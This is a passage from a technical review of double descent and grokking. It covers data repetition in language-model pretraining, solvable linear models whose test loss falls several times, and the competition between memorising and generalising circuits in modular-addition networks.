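Much smaller amounts of repetition also did harm. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, and so made up 10% of all the tokens, the model with 800 million weights performed almost as badly as one with 340 million. Hernandez and colleagues offer a rough calculation to explain this. A model with 800 million weights has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million about 2.2. If the larger model gives up half its capacity to memorise the repeated tenth perfectly, its average training loss is

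0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so the trade lowers the training loss. The model cannot memorise repeated text that it sees only a few times, and memorising a tiny repeated set takes up little capacity. The damage is therefore worst between these extremes.

They also found that the models got worse at copying text, which is a general skill. They tested this by giving models the same paragraph 11 times in a row, which should make the later copies easy to predict. When 3% of the training data was repeated at the most harmful rate, models predicted the copies as badly as models a third of their size, although their overall test loss matched that of models only about 13% smaller. Induction heads, the attention heads that find and continue earlier patterns, also got worse. Both declines are better evidence of a shift towards memorising than the rise in test loss, which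 could also come from overconfidence.

### Many passes over a small text

As unused text becomes scarce, researchers have begun to deliberately train language models for many epochs. In most of these runs, test loss rises but does not fall a second time. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models on fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Test loss reached its minimum after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose while training loss kept falling. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a 100-epoch run in which test loss reached its minimum, 4.015, at epoch 16 and then rose steadily until the end.

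The point in training at which loss starts to rise depends on model size. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), a model with 511 million weights reached its lowest loss at about 5.8 epochs, but models with 14, 31 and 59 million weights had no upturn by epoch 64. A rise smaller than 0.002 bits per byte of text does not count as an upturn. The smallest model's loss rose by 0.0015, which would have counted with a tolerance of 0.001.

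Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, fitted a formula to 21,345 runs of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. They describe the loss over epochs as U-shaped and estimate that a model with 10 billion weights could train on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before getting worse. They got that figure by extending the formula, which cannot predict a second fall in loss because it was built to describe a U-shaped curve.

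These results do not rule out a second fall later. Kubo and colleagues' network needed about 7,000 epochs to reach its turning point, and most of the language-model runs stop at 100 or fewer. In Hernandez and colleagues' models, the hump ended only after the repeated text was nearly memorised, so the test loss of a model far from that stage would still be rising. But training for thousands of epochs in the hope of a second fall would take a lot of compute, and there are ways to avoid the rise that take less.

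Averaging several models is one of them. Yang and colleagues found that averaging the scores of independently trained models reduced the late rise and delayed its start. In a simplified model with squared error, they write the loss of a group of E models as

C(cross) + [C(self) − C(cross)] / E

C(self) is the average squared error of one model. C(cross) is the average product of two different models' errors on the same input, so it measures the errors they share. If C(self) is 1.0 and C(cross) is 0.6, averaging the predictions of four models gives a loss of 0.7. When the number of weights equals the number of examples, C(self) keeps growing with training time but C(cross) stays bounded. In this simplified setting, the growing part of the error therefore differs between models and partly cancels when their predictions are averaged. Nakkiran and colleagues saw something similar in image networks,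 where a vote among five networks helped most near the threshold size.

Weight decay is another remedy. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trains a model with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of text. With the default weight decay of 0.1, the best run lasted 8 epochs. With the tuned value of 1.6, the best run lasted 16. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) estimates that strong weight decay cuts the penalty for repeating data by about 70%, though it makes the result slightly worse when training uses each text only once.

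A rising test loss does not always mean that a language model is getting worse at its tasks. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) includes an ordinary language model with a billion weights, trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its test loss rose, but on multiple-choice questions the gap between the losses of the wrong and the right answers kept widening. For example, if the loss on the right answer rises from 10 to 12 and the loss on the wrong one from 11 to 15, the gap grows from 1 to 3. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), by contrast, reports that a model trained further on mathematical text for up to 180 epochs became less accurate as its test loss began to rise. The rise came mainly from tokens that are hard to predict because many continuations are plausible. For such tokens, the one continuation in the training text may act somewhat like a noisy label.

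### Delayed generalisation in language-model pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in ten versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights, saved during its training. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each version to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, coding and other subjects. They reported local grokking, in which scores on some groups of questions rose well after the loss on related training texts had levelled off, but they did not find the synchronised jump seen on modular addition.

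The study's design makes this evidence weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the step from which the model answered them consistently correctly, so each group will show a jump in accuracy near its step, whatever the cause. They also point out that, because OLMoE was trained on most of its text only about once, its loss on a text could become low before it had trained on that text, which would normally count as generalisation. They didn't use test loss because they consider it a poor measure of a language model's abilities, so their results don't show how many times test loss falls.

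*Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a negative result from a single run. A transformer trained on simple arithmetic for 1.5 million steps reached about 98% accuracy on the kinds of problem in its training data but stayed at 0% on a held-out pair of numbers.

### How much these curves matter in practice

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argue that double descent and grokking are rarely a problem for people who train networks for real use. They point out that double descent over model size generally does not appear in the large studies of how language and vision models improve with size, and they attribute this to early stopping and other regularisation. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, which summarises the work by Nakkiran and colleagues, likewise says that the effect occurs without early stopping or other regularisation,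 although the full results include a run with mild weight decay that still shows a second fall over training time. Jeffares and van der Schaar say that grokking is mostly confined to small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. With other kinds of data, researchers have usually had to start training with much larger weights than normal to produce it.

The work on repeated text supports most of this. In language models, a second fall in test loss has so far appeared only when an extreme share of the training text was repeated, and good weight decay removes much of the rise that would come before it. Repetition is still a practical problem. Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating 10% of tokens made the model worse without producing a visible hump in test loss, so a developer who looked only for double descent would have missed the harm.

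Jeffares and van der Schaar think these phenomena are still worth studying because experiments on them require few resources and can expose errors in general theories. Double descent led researchers to reconsider the rule that a model complex enough to overfit will only get worse if it grows further, and work on grokking led Prieto and colleagues to a more stable version of softmax. But Jeffares and van der Schaar oppose giving each curve a separate explanation that predicts nothing else. They answer the objection that nobody can know in advance which theory will prove useful by arguing that a noisy estimate of usefulness is still better than a random one.

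To illustrate the danger with a parody, they took one published example of double descent and one of grokking, rounded the networks' weights to whole numbers and counted how many were prime. In both cases the count closely tracked test performance without using any test labels, but nobody would conclude that prime numbers make networks generalise. The same caution applies to the smoothness measurements and the unusually active neuron, because the evidence for both is so far mainly that they change at about the same time as test loss. Gamba and colleagues went further, using controls that identify cases in which smoothness fails to help.

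## Features learned at different speeds in models that can be solved exactly

A linear model trained with squared error has a bowl-shaped training loss with a single minimum. Gradient descent moves steadily down towards it, but the test loss can still fall, rise and fall again any number of times along the way. This happens when the model learns some features of its inputs much faster than others and overfits them at different times. Because such a model can be solved exactly, one can check that multiple descents don't require separate regions of solutions.

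### The test loss of a linear model

Suppose each example has d uncorrelated input features, x_1 to x_d, each with mean zero, and a label

y = θ_1 x_1 + … + θ_d x_d + noise

The model has a weight v_i in place of each true coefficient θ_i. If the features are correlated, one can first rotate the input space to find directions that are not, so "direction" below means one such feature. Let λ_i be the variance of feature i, which measures how strongly it varies from one example to the next. With many more examples than features, the training loss is close to

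L = ½ Σ λ_i (v_i − θ_i − e_i)² + constant

The term e_i comes from the label noise. It shifts the weight that fits the training set best from θ_i to θ_i + e_i.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that the training time t is the number of steps multiplied by their size. If all the weights start at zero, each one obeys dv_i/dt = −λ_i (v_i − θ_i − e_i), which has the solution

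v_i(t) = (θ_i + e_i)(1 − exp(−λ_i t))

Each weight approaches its best-fitting value at a rate set by λ_i alone. A weight with λ_i = 1 has covered 63% of the distance at t = 1, while a weight with λ_i = 0.01 takes until t = 100 to cover the same fraction.

Leaving out the noise in the test labels, which no model can predict, the test loss is Σ λ_i (v_i(t) − θ_i)². The difference in the bracket equals −θ_i exp(−λ_i t) + e_i (1 − exp(−λ_i t)). Since e_i is zero on average, the cross-term disappears when one squares this and averages over the noise, which leaves

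E(t) = Σ [ w_i² exp(−2λ_i t) + σ_i² (1 − exp(−λ_i t))² ]

Here w_i² stands for λ_i θ_i², the test loss from not having learned direction i at all. It measures the signal in that direction. The noise σ_i² is λ_i times the average of e_i², the test loss from completely fitting the noise in direction i.

A clean direction, with σ_i² = 0, has only the first term, so its contribution falls throughout training. In a noisy direction the first term falls while the second rises. Their sum starts at w_i², ends at σ_i², and has its minimum in between, at

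t = ln(1 + w_i²/σ_i²) / λ_i

The value there is w_i²σ_i²/(w_i² + σ_i²), which is lower than the value at either end, so a noisy direction always gives a U-shaped curve. With w² = σ² = 1, for example, the contribution falls from 1 to 0.5 and then rises back to 1. A smaller λ stretches the same curve over a longer time.

### Two descents, then three

In one example, a fast noisy direction has λ = 1, w² = 1 and σ² = 1, and a slow clean one has λ = 0.01, w² = 1 and σ² = 0. The slow direction is a feature that varies little but has a large coefficient, θ = 10. The total test loss starts at 2. At about t = 0.7, the loss from the fast direction is at its lowest and the model has barely learned the slow one, so the total is 1.49. By about t = 4.7, the model has fitted nearly all the noise in the fast direction, and the total has risen to 1.89. After that, almost all the change comes from learning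 the slow direction, which brings the total down to 1.

The overfitting remains after the second fall. At the end, the fast direction still contributes its full 1 to the test loss, which is lower only because the slow direction no longer contributes anything. Kubo and colleagues' largest network also kept fitting its wrong labels while its test loss fell for the second time.

A third descent needs only one more direction. Let the direction with λ = 0.01 be noisy as well, with σ² = 1, and add a clean one with λ = 0.0001 and w² = 1:

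| Time | Fast, noisy | Medium, noisy | Slow, clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| about 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.49 |
| about 4.7 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 2.89 |
| about 70 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 2.49 |
| about 470 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 2.89 |
| very late | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The test loss rises by about 0.4 each time between descents, well above any reasonable tolerance. Each additional noisy direction, again learned a hundred times more slowly than the last, adds another descent.

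The test loss rises substantially before its second fall only if the speeds are far apart. If the model in the two-direction example learns the slow direction only ten times more slowly than the fast one, the rise shrinks from 0.41 to 0.10. If it learns the slow direction half as fast as the fast one, the second fall disappears, and the test loss falls from 2 to 0.88 and then rises to 1.

Single runs of this model can also have these descents, so they do not come only from averaging over the noise. Suppose the noise makes the best-fitting weight in the fast direction twice the true coefficient. The weight then passes through the true value on its way there, and the test loss falls from 2 to 0.99, rises to 1.88, and falls again to 1. If noise of the same size has the opposite sign, the best-fitting weight is zero, so the weight never moves and the test loss falls only once, from 2 to 1. The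 curve with values 2, 1.49, 1.89 and 1 is the average of these two cases. A model with many directions at each speed contains both cases in every run, so each run stays close to the average.

In all these runs, the training loss falls throughout, so once the weights enter a region where it is below a given threshold, they never leave. Each such region is a solid ellipsoid around the single minimum, so the straight line between any two points in it stays inside. Someone who saw only the test loss might still conclude that the model had settled into three solutions in turn.

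### Which directions are noisy

Researchers studied these curves long before the phrase "double descent" existed. Chauvin (1990), in *Generalization Dynamics in LMS Trained Linear Networks*, predicted that the test loss of a linear network "might sometimes weave within a computable range during extended training", depending on its initial weights. Baldi and Chauvin (1991), in *Temporal evolution of generalization during learning in linear networks*, showed that the curve also depends critically on the characteristics of the noise. Under certain simple assumptions, small enough initial weights give the curve a single minimum, and so a single best time to stop training. The three-direction example starts from zero and has two minima before its final fall, so it must break those assumptions.

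Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, derive the same sum of U-shaped curves for gradient descent with ordinary steps. They prove that this sum closely approximates the true test loss when examples far outnumber features. Such a model has too few weights to match noisy labels exactly, so double descent over training time, unlike double descent over model size, does not require a model that can fit its whole training set. Heckel and Yilmaz conclude that the two kinds of double descent have different causes, and that the effective model complexity of Nakkiran and colleagues does not explain double descent over training time.

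In this model the noise is the same in every direction, σ²/n for n examples with noise variance σ². Heckel and Yilmaz's example has two features with equal signal, one of which the model learns about 44 times more slowly. Each feature's contribution to the test loss is U-shaped over training, so the total can fall, rise and fall again, but it must rise once more when the model starts to fit the noise in the slow feature. The second fall can last until the end of training only if the slowest direction has no noise.

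Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, build this requirement into their model. Their inputs vary equally in all directions across the population, so a direction is learned slowly only because the training sample happens to vary little along it. Uniform label noise would distort these slow directions most, and late training would then raise the test loss. They therefore add noise only to directions whose variance in the sample is at least 1, the average. With about as many features as examples, test loss falls throughout training when there is little noise. Above a first noise threshold, it shows double descent and is lowest at the end of training. Above a second threshold, it still shows double descent, but the first minimum is lower, so stopping early is best.

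The two-direction example behaves the same way. When the noise in the fast direction is σ² = 0.2, the test loss falls throughout training. At σ² = 0.25, a small rise appears. Above about σ² = 1.6, the first minimum is lower than the final value.

Stephenson and Lee then looked for the thresholds in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with up to 10% of the labels wrong and ten runs for each setting. At the standard width, double descent began to appear with 2.5% wrong labels. Test error was lowest at the end of training with up to 5% wrong labels, but at the first minimum with 10%. In a network about 1.4 times as wide, it was lowest at the end with up to 7.5% wrong labels. Nakkiran and colleagues, however, found final errors below the first minimum with 10% wrong labels, so the upper threshold evidently depends on the details of training.

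The linear model predicts that double descent disappears again when there are many more features than examples, but Stephenson and Lee did not see this in their widest networks. They suggest that these networks may still have been too narrow. They also leave open which kind of noise in a linear model best represents wrong labels in a deep network. This choice matters because the double descent in their model results from their decision to keep the slow directions free of noise.

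### Changing the speeds

If differences in speed cause the second fall, removing them should remove it. In the two-direction example, giving the slow direction a step size 100 times larger makes both directions learn at the same rate. The test loss then falls from 2 to 0.67 and rises to 1, with no second fall. Its lowest value is below any reached in the original run, although the model still ends at the same minimum of the training loss.

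Heckel and Yilmaz prove a general version of this for their linear model. They give a formula that sets each feature's step size so that all the U-shaped curves reach their minima at the same time. Stopping at that time gives the lowest test loss that any choice of step sizes and stopping time can achieve under their approximation.

They applied the same idea to deep networks by setting a step size for each layer, since it can't be set for each feature. They first computed how strongly the outputs of an untrained five-layer convolutional network respond to changes in its weights. The combinations of weights with the strongest effect were mostly in the last layer, so that layer should learn fastest. The network showed double descent when trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels and the same step size for every layer. Using a smaller step size for the last layer removed the double descent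 and reduced the lowest test error. In ResNet-18, using smaller step sizes for the later half of the layers also removed double descent.

In the five-layer network, the smaller steps did not just postpone the rise until after the end of the run, because the lowest test error also improved. Changing the step sizes does not change the loss surface, so the double descent in these networks is not a property of the surface alone. But a deep network has many minima, and training with different step sizes may lead it to a different one, which cannot happen in the linear model.

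Stephenson and Lee tried removing the slow features. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and principal component analysis expresses it as a weighted sum of 3,072 patterns, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first patterns are mostly large and blurry. When Stephenson and Lee kept only the first 100, which account for 90% of the variance, the double descent in ResNet18 disappeared. Test error increased, which suggests the discarded details were useful.

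This matches the linear model, but the training images had lost their fine detail and the test images had not, so part of the damage may come from this mismatch. It is also uncertain whether a deep network learns features in the order of their variance. Stephenson and Lee expect "some correspondence" because very wide networks behave almost linearly.

Their other method used an approximate formula to set the last layer's weights, at each point in training, to the values they would reach if that layer alone trained forever on the current features. The earlier layers trained as usual. With anything from 0% to 40% of the labels wrong, the resulting networks showed no double descent, and their test error was equal to or lower than that of ordinary training. This indicates that much of the temporary rise in test error came from the last layer being only partly trained. The method does not speed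 up the learning of slow features in the earlier layers.

The procedure comes to fit the training set without a peak in test error, so reaching the effective-model-complexity threshold is not enough to cause one. Stephenson and Lee call this "strictly speaking" a counterexample to the effective-model-complexity hypothesis. But the hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall near the threshold, so a curve with no rise does not contradict it.

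### Many directions at once

Real training sets rarely have so many examples that every direction behaves independently. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, solved a linear model in which the numbers of examples and features are both very large and in a fixed ratio. A "teacher" produces the labels from hidden inputs, and a "student" sees the same inputs after a matrix has stretched some directions and shrunk others. The student's test loss depends on only two numbers:

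test loss = ½ (1 + Q − 2R)

R measures how well the student's weights line up with the teacher's, and Q measures the size of the student's weights, both after allowing for the stretching. Better alignment lowers the test loss, and larger weights raise it. With two groups of features, R rises in two steps, one for each group. As the student overfits the fast features, it begins to fit the slow ones, which produces the second descent.

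In their main example, the matrix stretches one group of features 100 times as much as the other, and they describe the first group as learning 100 times faster. The factor should be 10,000, because in their formula the speed depends on the square of the stretching. Either factor is large enough to separate the two falls in test loss.

The same analysis explains how weight decay can remove the second descent. Pezeshki and colleagues show that stopping after time t has nearly the same effect as training to the end with an extra penalty on large weights. This penalty is proportional to 1/t, so it weakens as training continues. If there is also a fixed penalty, the total can never fall below it, and the student never fully learns features that are slow enough. In the solved model, strong regularisation prevents overfitting, a medium amount gives a U-shaped curve, and a small amount gives double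 descent. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels showed the same three patterns at different levels of weight decay. The match is only qualitative, since the solved model's plot shows squared error and the ResNet's shows the share of misclassified images.

*Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (Bodin and Macris, 2021) derives the whole test-loss curve during training for a network with a fixed, random first layer and a trained second layer. Because only the second layer changes, the training loss is again bowl-shaped. The derivation assumes that certain random quantities settle to fixed values as the network grows, and simulations agree with the results. With twice as many random features as examples, noisy labels, large initial weights and a small penalty on large weights, test loss falls, rises slightly for a long time, then falls again. The second fall comes so late that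 it is easiest to see on a logarithmic time axis.

When there are far more random features than examples, the test loss has a plateau instead of a hump. It drops, levels off, and drops again long after the training loss has stopped changing. This counts as a single descent under the definition used here. Bodin and Macris compare it to grokking but say that the two are not entirely similar. The result does show that a long delay between fitting the training set and improving on unseen examples can occur in a model with a bowl-shaped loss.

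Bodin and Macris (2022) later found more than two descents in test loss over time, which they describe as "ripples". In *Gradient Flow in the Gaussian Covariate Model*, they divided the input features into three groups, with variances in the ratio 1 to 0.01 to 0.0001, as in the three-direction example. The ripples appear with as many training examples as input dimensions. The model's learning speeds fall into three separate clusters, each acting on its own time scale.

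The labels in this case contain no noise, and the rises are probably due to the limited number of examples. Features that are uncorrelated in the population are slightly correlated in any finite sample. Before the model learns the slow features, the part of the label that depends on them therefore acts like noise, and the model partly fits it using the fast features. This effect disappears as the model learns the slow features, so some of the overfitting in the fast directions can correct itself later, unlike in the worked example.

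### Adding a second layer

In a one-layer linear model, the variance of a feature decides how fast the model learns it. A second trained layer changes this, even if the network still computes a linear function. Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, start the weights in a special arrangement that keeps the directions independent. In each direction, the network's overall weight z is the product of one number from each layer, and it changes according to

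dz/dt = √(γ² + 4η²z²) (s − λz)

Here λ is again the variance of the input, and s is the strength of the relation between that input and the output in the training set. The learning rate is η (the geometric mean of the layers' rates if they differ), and γ measures the imbalance between the layers at the start. The weight always ends at s/λ, the best fit. If the first layer is frozen, η is zero and the speed is proportional to λ, as in the one-layer model. If the layers start in balance, γ is zero and the speed near the end is proportional to s.

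In the two-direction worked example, the slow direction has λ = 0.01 and a true coefficient of 10, so without noise its s is 0.1, while the fast direction's is 1. A balanced two-layer network would therefore learn the slow direction ten times more slowly than the fast one, rather than a hundred times more slowly. The extra layer narrows the gap in speed that the second fall in test loss depends on.

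Balanced layers also cause a delay at the start, because the growth rate of z is proportional to z itself while z is small. If z starts at a thousandth of its final value, reaching 10% of that value takes slightly more than half the time needed to reach 90%. In the one-layer model, by contrast, a weight that starts at zero moves fastest at the beginning.

Olmin and Lindsten show that the test loss is still approximately a sum of separate curves, one for each direction. They derive necessary conditions for double descent and find that it can arise in a way that is impossible in the one-layer model. Double descent can therefore depend on differences in the strength of the input–output relation as well as in input variance. They expect deeper networks may add further factors, which nobody has yet identified.

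### Several peaks over model size or sample size

Some papers on "multiple descent" plot test loss against the number of weights or examples, so their peaks have a different meaning from peaks during training. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob, October 2026) gives the most extreme case so far. It studies a linear model with m random features, trained on data from several sources. The same rule relates inputs to labels in every source, and the labels have no noise, but the inputs differ greatly in scale, as they might if two hospitals recorded the same measurements in different units.

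With K sources whose scales are far enough apart, and more input dimensions than examples, the test loss has K peaks as m grows. The first comes when m equals the number of examples from the source with the largest scale, the second when m equals the total from the two sources with the largest scales, and so on. In one experiment with four sources of 50, 100, 200 and 250 examples, the peaks appeared at m = 50, 150, 350 and 600. Earlier explanations of triple descent relied on label noise and nonlinear activation functions, and this model has neither. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob also found the extra peak with two sources made from images of handwritten digits, and with two made from CIFAR-10.

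Each value of m gives a separate model, so none of these peaks occurs during training. Large differences in scale cause multiple descent over both training time and model size. They determine when a model learns each feature during training, and which group of examples a model of a given size has just enough freedom to fit.

The number of peaks in test loss over sample size also does not determine the number over training time, or vice versa. In their 2022 model with three groups of features, Bodin and Macris find peaks over sample size when there are about one-third and two-thirds as many examples as input dimensions. The ripples over time are clearest when there are as many examples as input dimensions. In the random-feature model they studied in 2021, they find two spikes over sample size, one where the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions and one where it equals the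 number of random features. The first spike seems to develop earlier in training than the second. The curve over sample size therefore changes during training, and a plot of test loss against either sample size or time shows little about the other curve.

### What carries over to deep networks

The worked example shows that test loss can descend two, three or more times even when the training loss is a single bowl. Multiple descents therefore do not imply that the weights moved between separate regions of solutions. Neither does a long delay before the last descent, since learning along the slowest direction can be arbitrarily slow.

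The example cannot show whether deep networks have separate regions, because the bowl-shaped loss of a linear model with squared error cannot contain any. Its features are also fixed, whereas a deep network changes its features as it learns. Heckel and Yilmaz extend their theory to a two-layer ReLU network by making it so wide that it behaves almost linearly. Their theorem requires a width that grows at least with the tenth power of the number of examples, which is already 10²⁰ for 100 examples, although they note that the exponent can be improved. They also prove only an upper limit on the test loss. The limit is built from the same U-shaped pieces, but the test loss could lie below it and have a different shape.

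Even very small networks can have separate low-loss regions, and these regions can generalise equally well. Take a two-layer linear network with one weight in each layer, a and b, trained to output its input unchanged. It does so whenever ab = 1, which gives two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path between the curves must cross a point where a or b is zero, and the loss ½(ab − 1)² there is 0.5. The networks on either side of this barrier compute the same function, so they have the same test loss. With a second hidden unit, the two curves become part of one connected set.

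## Competition between memorising and generalising components

A linear model can overfit one feature while it is still learning another, because its output is the sum of both features' contributions. Several explanations of delayed generalisation similarly propose that a memorising component and a generalising component exist in the same weights and both add to every score. In these explanations, training gradually changes the components' strengths instead of replacing one complete solution with another, and the test loss depends on which component is stronger.

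### Two components, one output

Suppose a network chooses between two answers. Memorisation adds m to the score of the right answer on training examples, but to the score of the wrong answer on unseen ones. The general rule adds g to the right answer on both. The losses are then

training loss = ln(1 + e^(−m−g))

test loss = ln(1 + e^(m−g))

Let memorisation grow first and the general rule second. After that, memorisation shrinks while the rule grows a little more:

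| m | g | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.0003 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.0000001 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.0000008 | 0.00005 |

Test loss rises once and falls once, so this run has one descent. Test accuracy goes from 0 to 100% when g overtakes m, however slowly g grows, so a sudden jump in accuracy does not require a sudden change inside the network. Test loss can also fall without further learning of the rule. If g stays at 8 while m shrinks from 8 to 2, test loss drops from 0.69 to 0.0025.

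After the first stage, m + g never drops below 8, so the training loss never rises above 0.0004. The pairs (m, g) with m + g ≥ 8 form a single connected region. The line m = g divides this region into a memorising part and a generalising part, but the training loss does not change in any distinctive way at that line. A network of this kind could therefore move from one solution to the other without crossing a barrier in the training loss. The example cannot show that real networks do so, because m and g summarise many thousands of weights.

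These two components also cannot produce an early fall in test loss, because growing memorisation only raises it. An early fall requires a third component, such as a rule of thumb that the network learns before it memorises anything. If the rule of thumb is right on 80% of examples and adds 1 to whichever answer it predicts, test loss first falls from 0.69 to 0.51. It then climbs to 7.4 as m reaches 8 and drops almost to zero afterwards, which makes two descents.

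### Measuring both components in modular addition

Nanda and colleagues could measure the two components separately because they had worked out the generalising one, which adds numbers as angles on a circle. Their network's first layer turns the numbers a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 for a frequency k. The attention and hidden layers then combine these with the identity

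cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. The output layers use a similar identity to score the candidate answers. The main network's five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To check this account, they removed parts of the trained network's computation. Ten directions in its hidden layer carry the sines and cosines of the five key frequencies. Removing them raised the loss from 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. By the end of training, the network relies on the Fourier method alone, and whatever else remains slightly raises the loss.

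Nanda and colleagues then applied the same kind of removal to earlier stages of the run. A Fourier transform rewrites the network's scores, over all pairs a and b, as a sum of waves. Restricted loss is the loss when only a constant and the waves at the key frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the generalising component works alone. Excluded loss is the training loss when only the key frequencies are removed. They expected memorisation to be spread over many frequencies, so removing the five key ones should hardly affect it. Excluded loss therefore measures how well the network could fit its training set by memorising alone.

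In the two-class example, restricted loss is ln(1 + e^(−g)) and excluded loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). When g grows from 0 to 8, restricted loss falls from 0.69 to 0.0003, although test loss at the end of this stage is still only as good as guessing. When m shrinks to 2, excluded loss rises to 0.13.

The main run has three phases. Each step uses the whole training set, so steps and epochs are the same.

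| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup. Four other runs with different starting weights went through the same phases. All finished memorising by about step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

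These measurements are good evidence that the two components coexist, because they come from removing each one and observing the effect. Unlike in the two-class example, memorisation weakens while the circuit is still growing, since excluded loss starts to rise at step 1,400. Excluded loss then levels off during cleanup, which suggests that the remaining memorising weights no longer contribute much to the fit on the training set, although they still disturb the answers on unseen pairs.

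Both measures require the finished network's key frequencies, so nobody could have calculated either measure during the run. Nanda and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest. But any version of these measures still requires a task whose general rule researchers have already decoded.

On other tasks, the generalising component may not form late. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) finds that, on tasks that require combining facts, transformers that grokked follow the same reasoning paths as those that did not. It concludes that grokking fits memorised facts into circuits that already exist. It also describes "fake grokking", in which test performance improves late but no such circuit forms. A late fall in test loss therefore does not by itself show that a new circuit has taken over.

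### Why the balance shifts

The training loss is already tiny after memorisation, so something else must favour the general rule. Nanda and colleagues attribute the shift to weight decay, since the Fourier circuit does the same job with smaller weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this idea into a theory with testable predictions. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from weights with a small norm. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

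cross-entropy + (α/2) P²

where P is the norm of all the weights and α is the strength of the decay. Larger scores reduce the first term but need larger weights, which increase the second. Once both circuits fit the training set, gradient descent can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

Varma and colleagues built a simulation to check that this could produce grokking. The simulation has two fixed tables of answers, one memorising and one generalising, each with an adjustable strength. A strength s adds P² s^(2/κ) to the squared norm, with P = 2 for the memorising table, P = 1 for the generalising one, and κ = 1.2. The exponent models a network with κ layers, where multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the scores by c^κ.

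With these numbers, a total strength of 8 has a weight-decay penalty of 128 if it all comes from memorising, and 32 if it all comes from generalising. The penalty is lowest, at 29.6, when about 7.1 of the strength comes from generalising and 0.9 from memorising, so weight decay leaves a little memorisation in place. If κ is 2 or more, the penalty is lowest with no memorisation at all.

Efficiency alone would not cause a delay, so the generalising table must also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues arranged this by making each strength the product of two numbers, one of which started at 0.005 for the generalising table and at 1 for the memorising table. Test loss then fell late, as in grokking. It never fell when they made the generalising table the less efficient of the two, and it fell without delay when both tables learned at the same speed. These conditions are therefore sufficient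 for grokking in a model built to meet them. Their account leaves open why real generalising circuits are slower to learn.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

One of the theory's main predictions is a critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient and above which generalising is. A memorising circuit must store each new training example, so its weights must grow to produce the same scores. A general rule already covers the new example, so its weights should not need to grow.

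Varma and colleagues first measured separately how large the weights must be to reach a given score by memorising and by generalising. They trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and compared them with networks whose scores came almost entirely from the Fourier method. The memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the generalising ones needed weights of about the same size for every dataset. The weight size needed also varied a lot between runs with different starting weights.

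If the critical size exists, a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising when its training set becomes small enough. The researchers called this ungrokking, and tested it by training networks on all 12,769 pairs of the mod-113 table and then continuing training on a subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, though the networks still fitted the remaining training examples. Forgetting usually comes from training on new material, but these networks saw no new examples. Ungrokking also occurred on many of the nine other tasks tested.

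The theory also predicts that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, because changing the strength scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. Experiments confirmed this for addition and most of the other tasks. One observation by Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with this prediction. Their networks, trained with p = 53 on 30% of the table, never generalised at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. But weaker decay also slows the transition, so the runs at 1 may have been too short.

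Near the critical size, neither circuit has a clear advantage, and a network might end up with a mixture of the two. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy. Under the theory it is possible but not certain, because one circuit could also take over completely. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six clearly ended in this state, and others stayed in it temporarily. One network they studied more closely reached a test accuracy of about 0.55 and remained there for ten million epochs. Then the norm of its weights suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 1. They suspect that it had learned a more efficient version of the generalising circuit.

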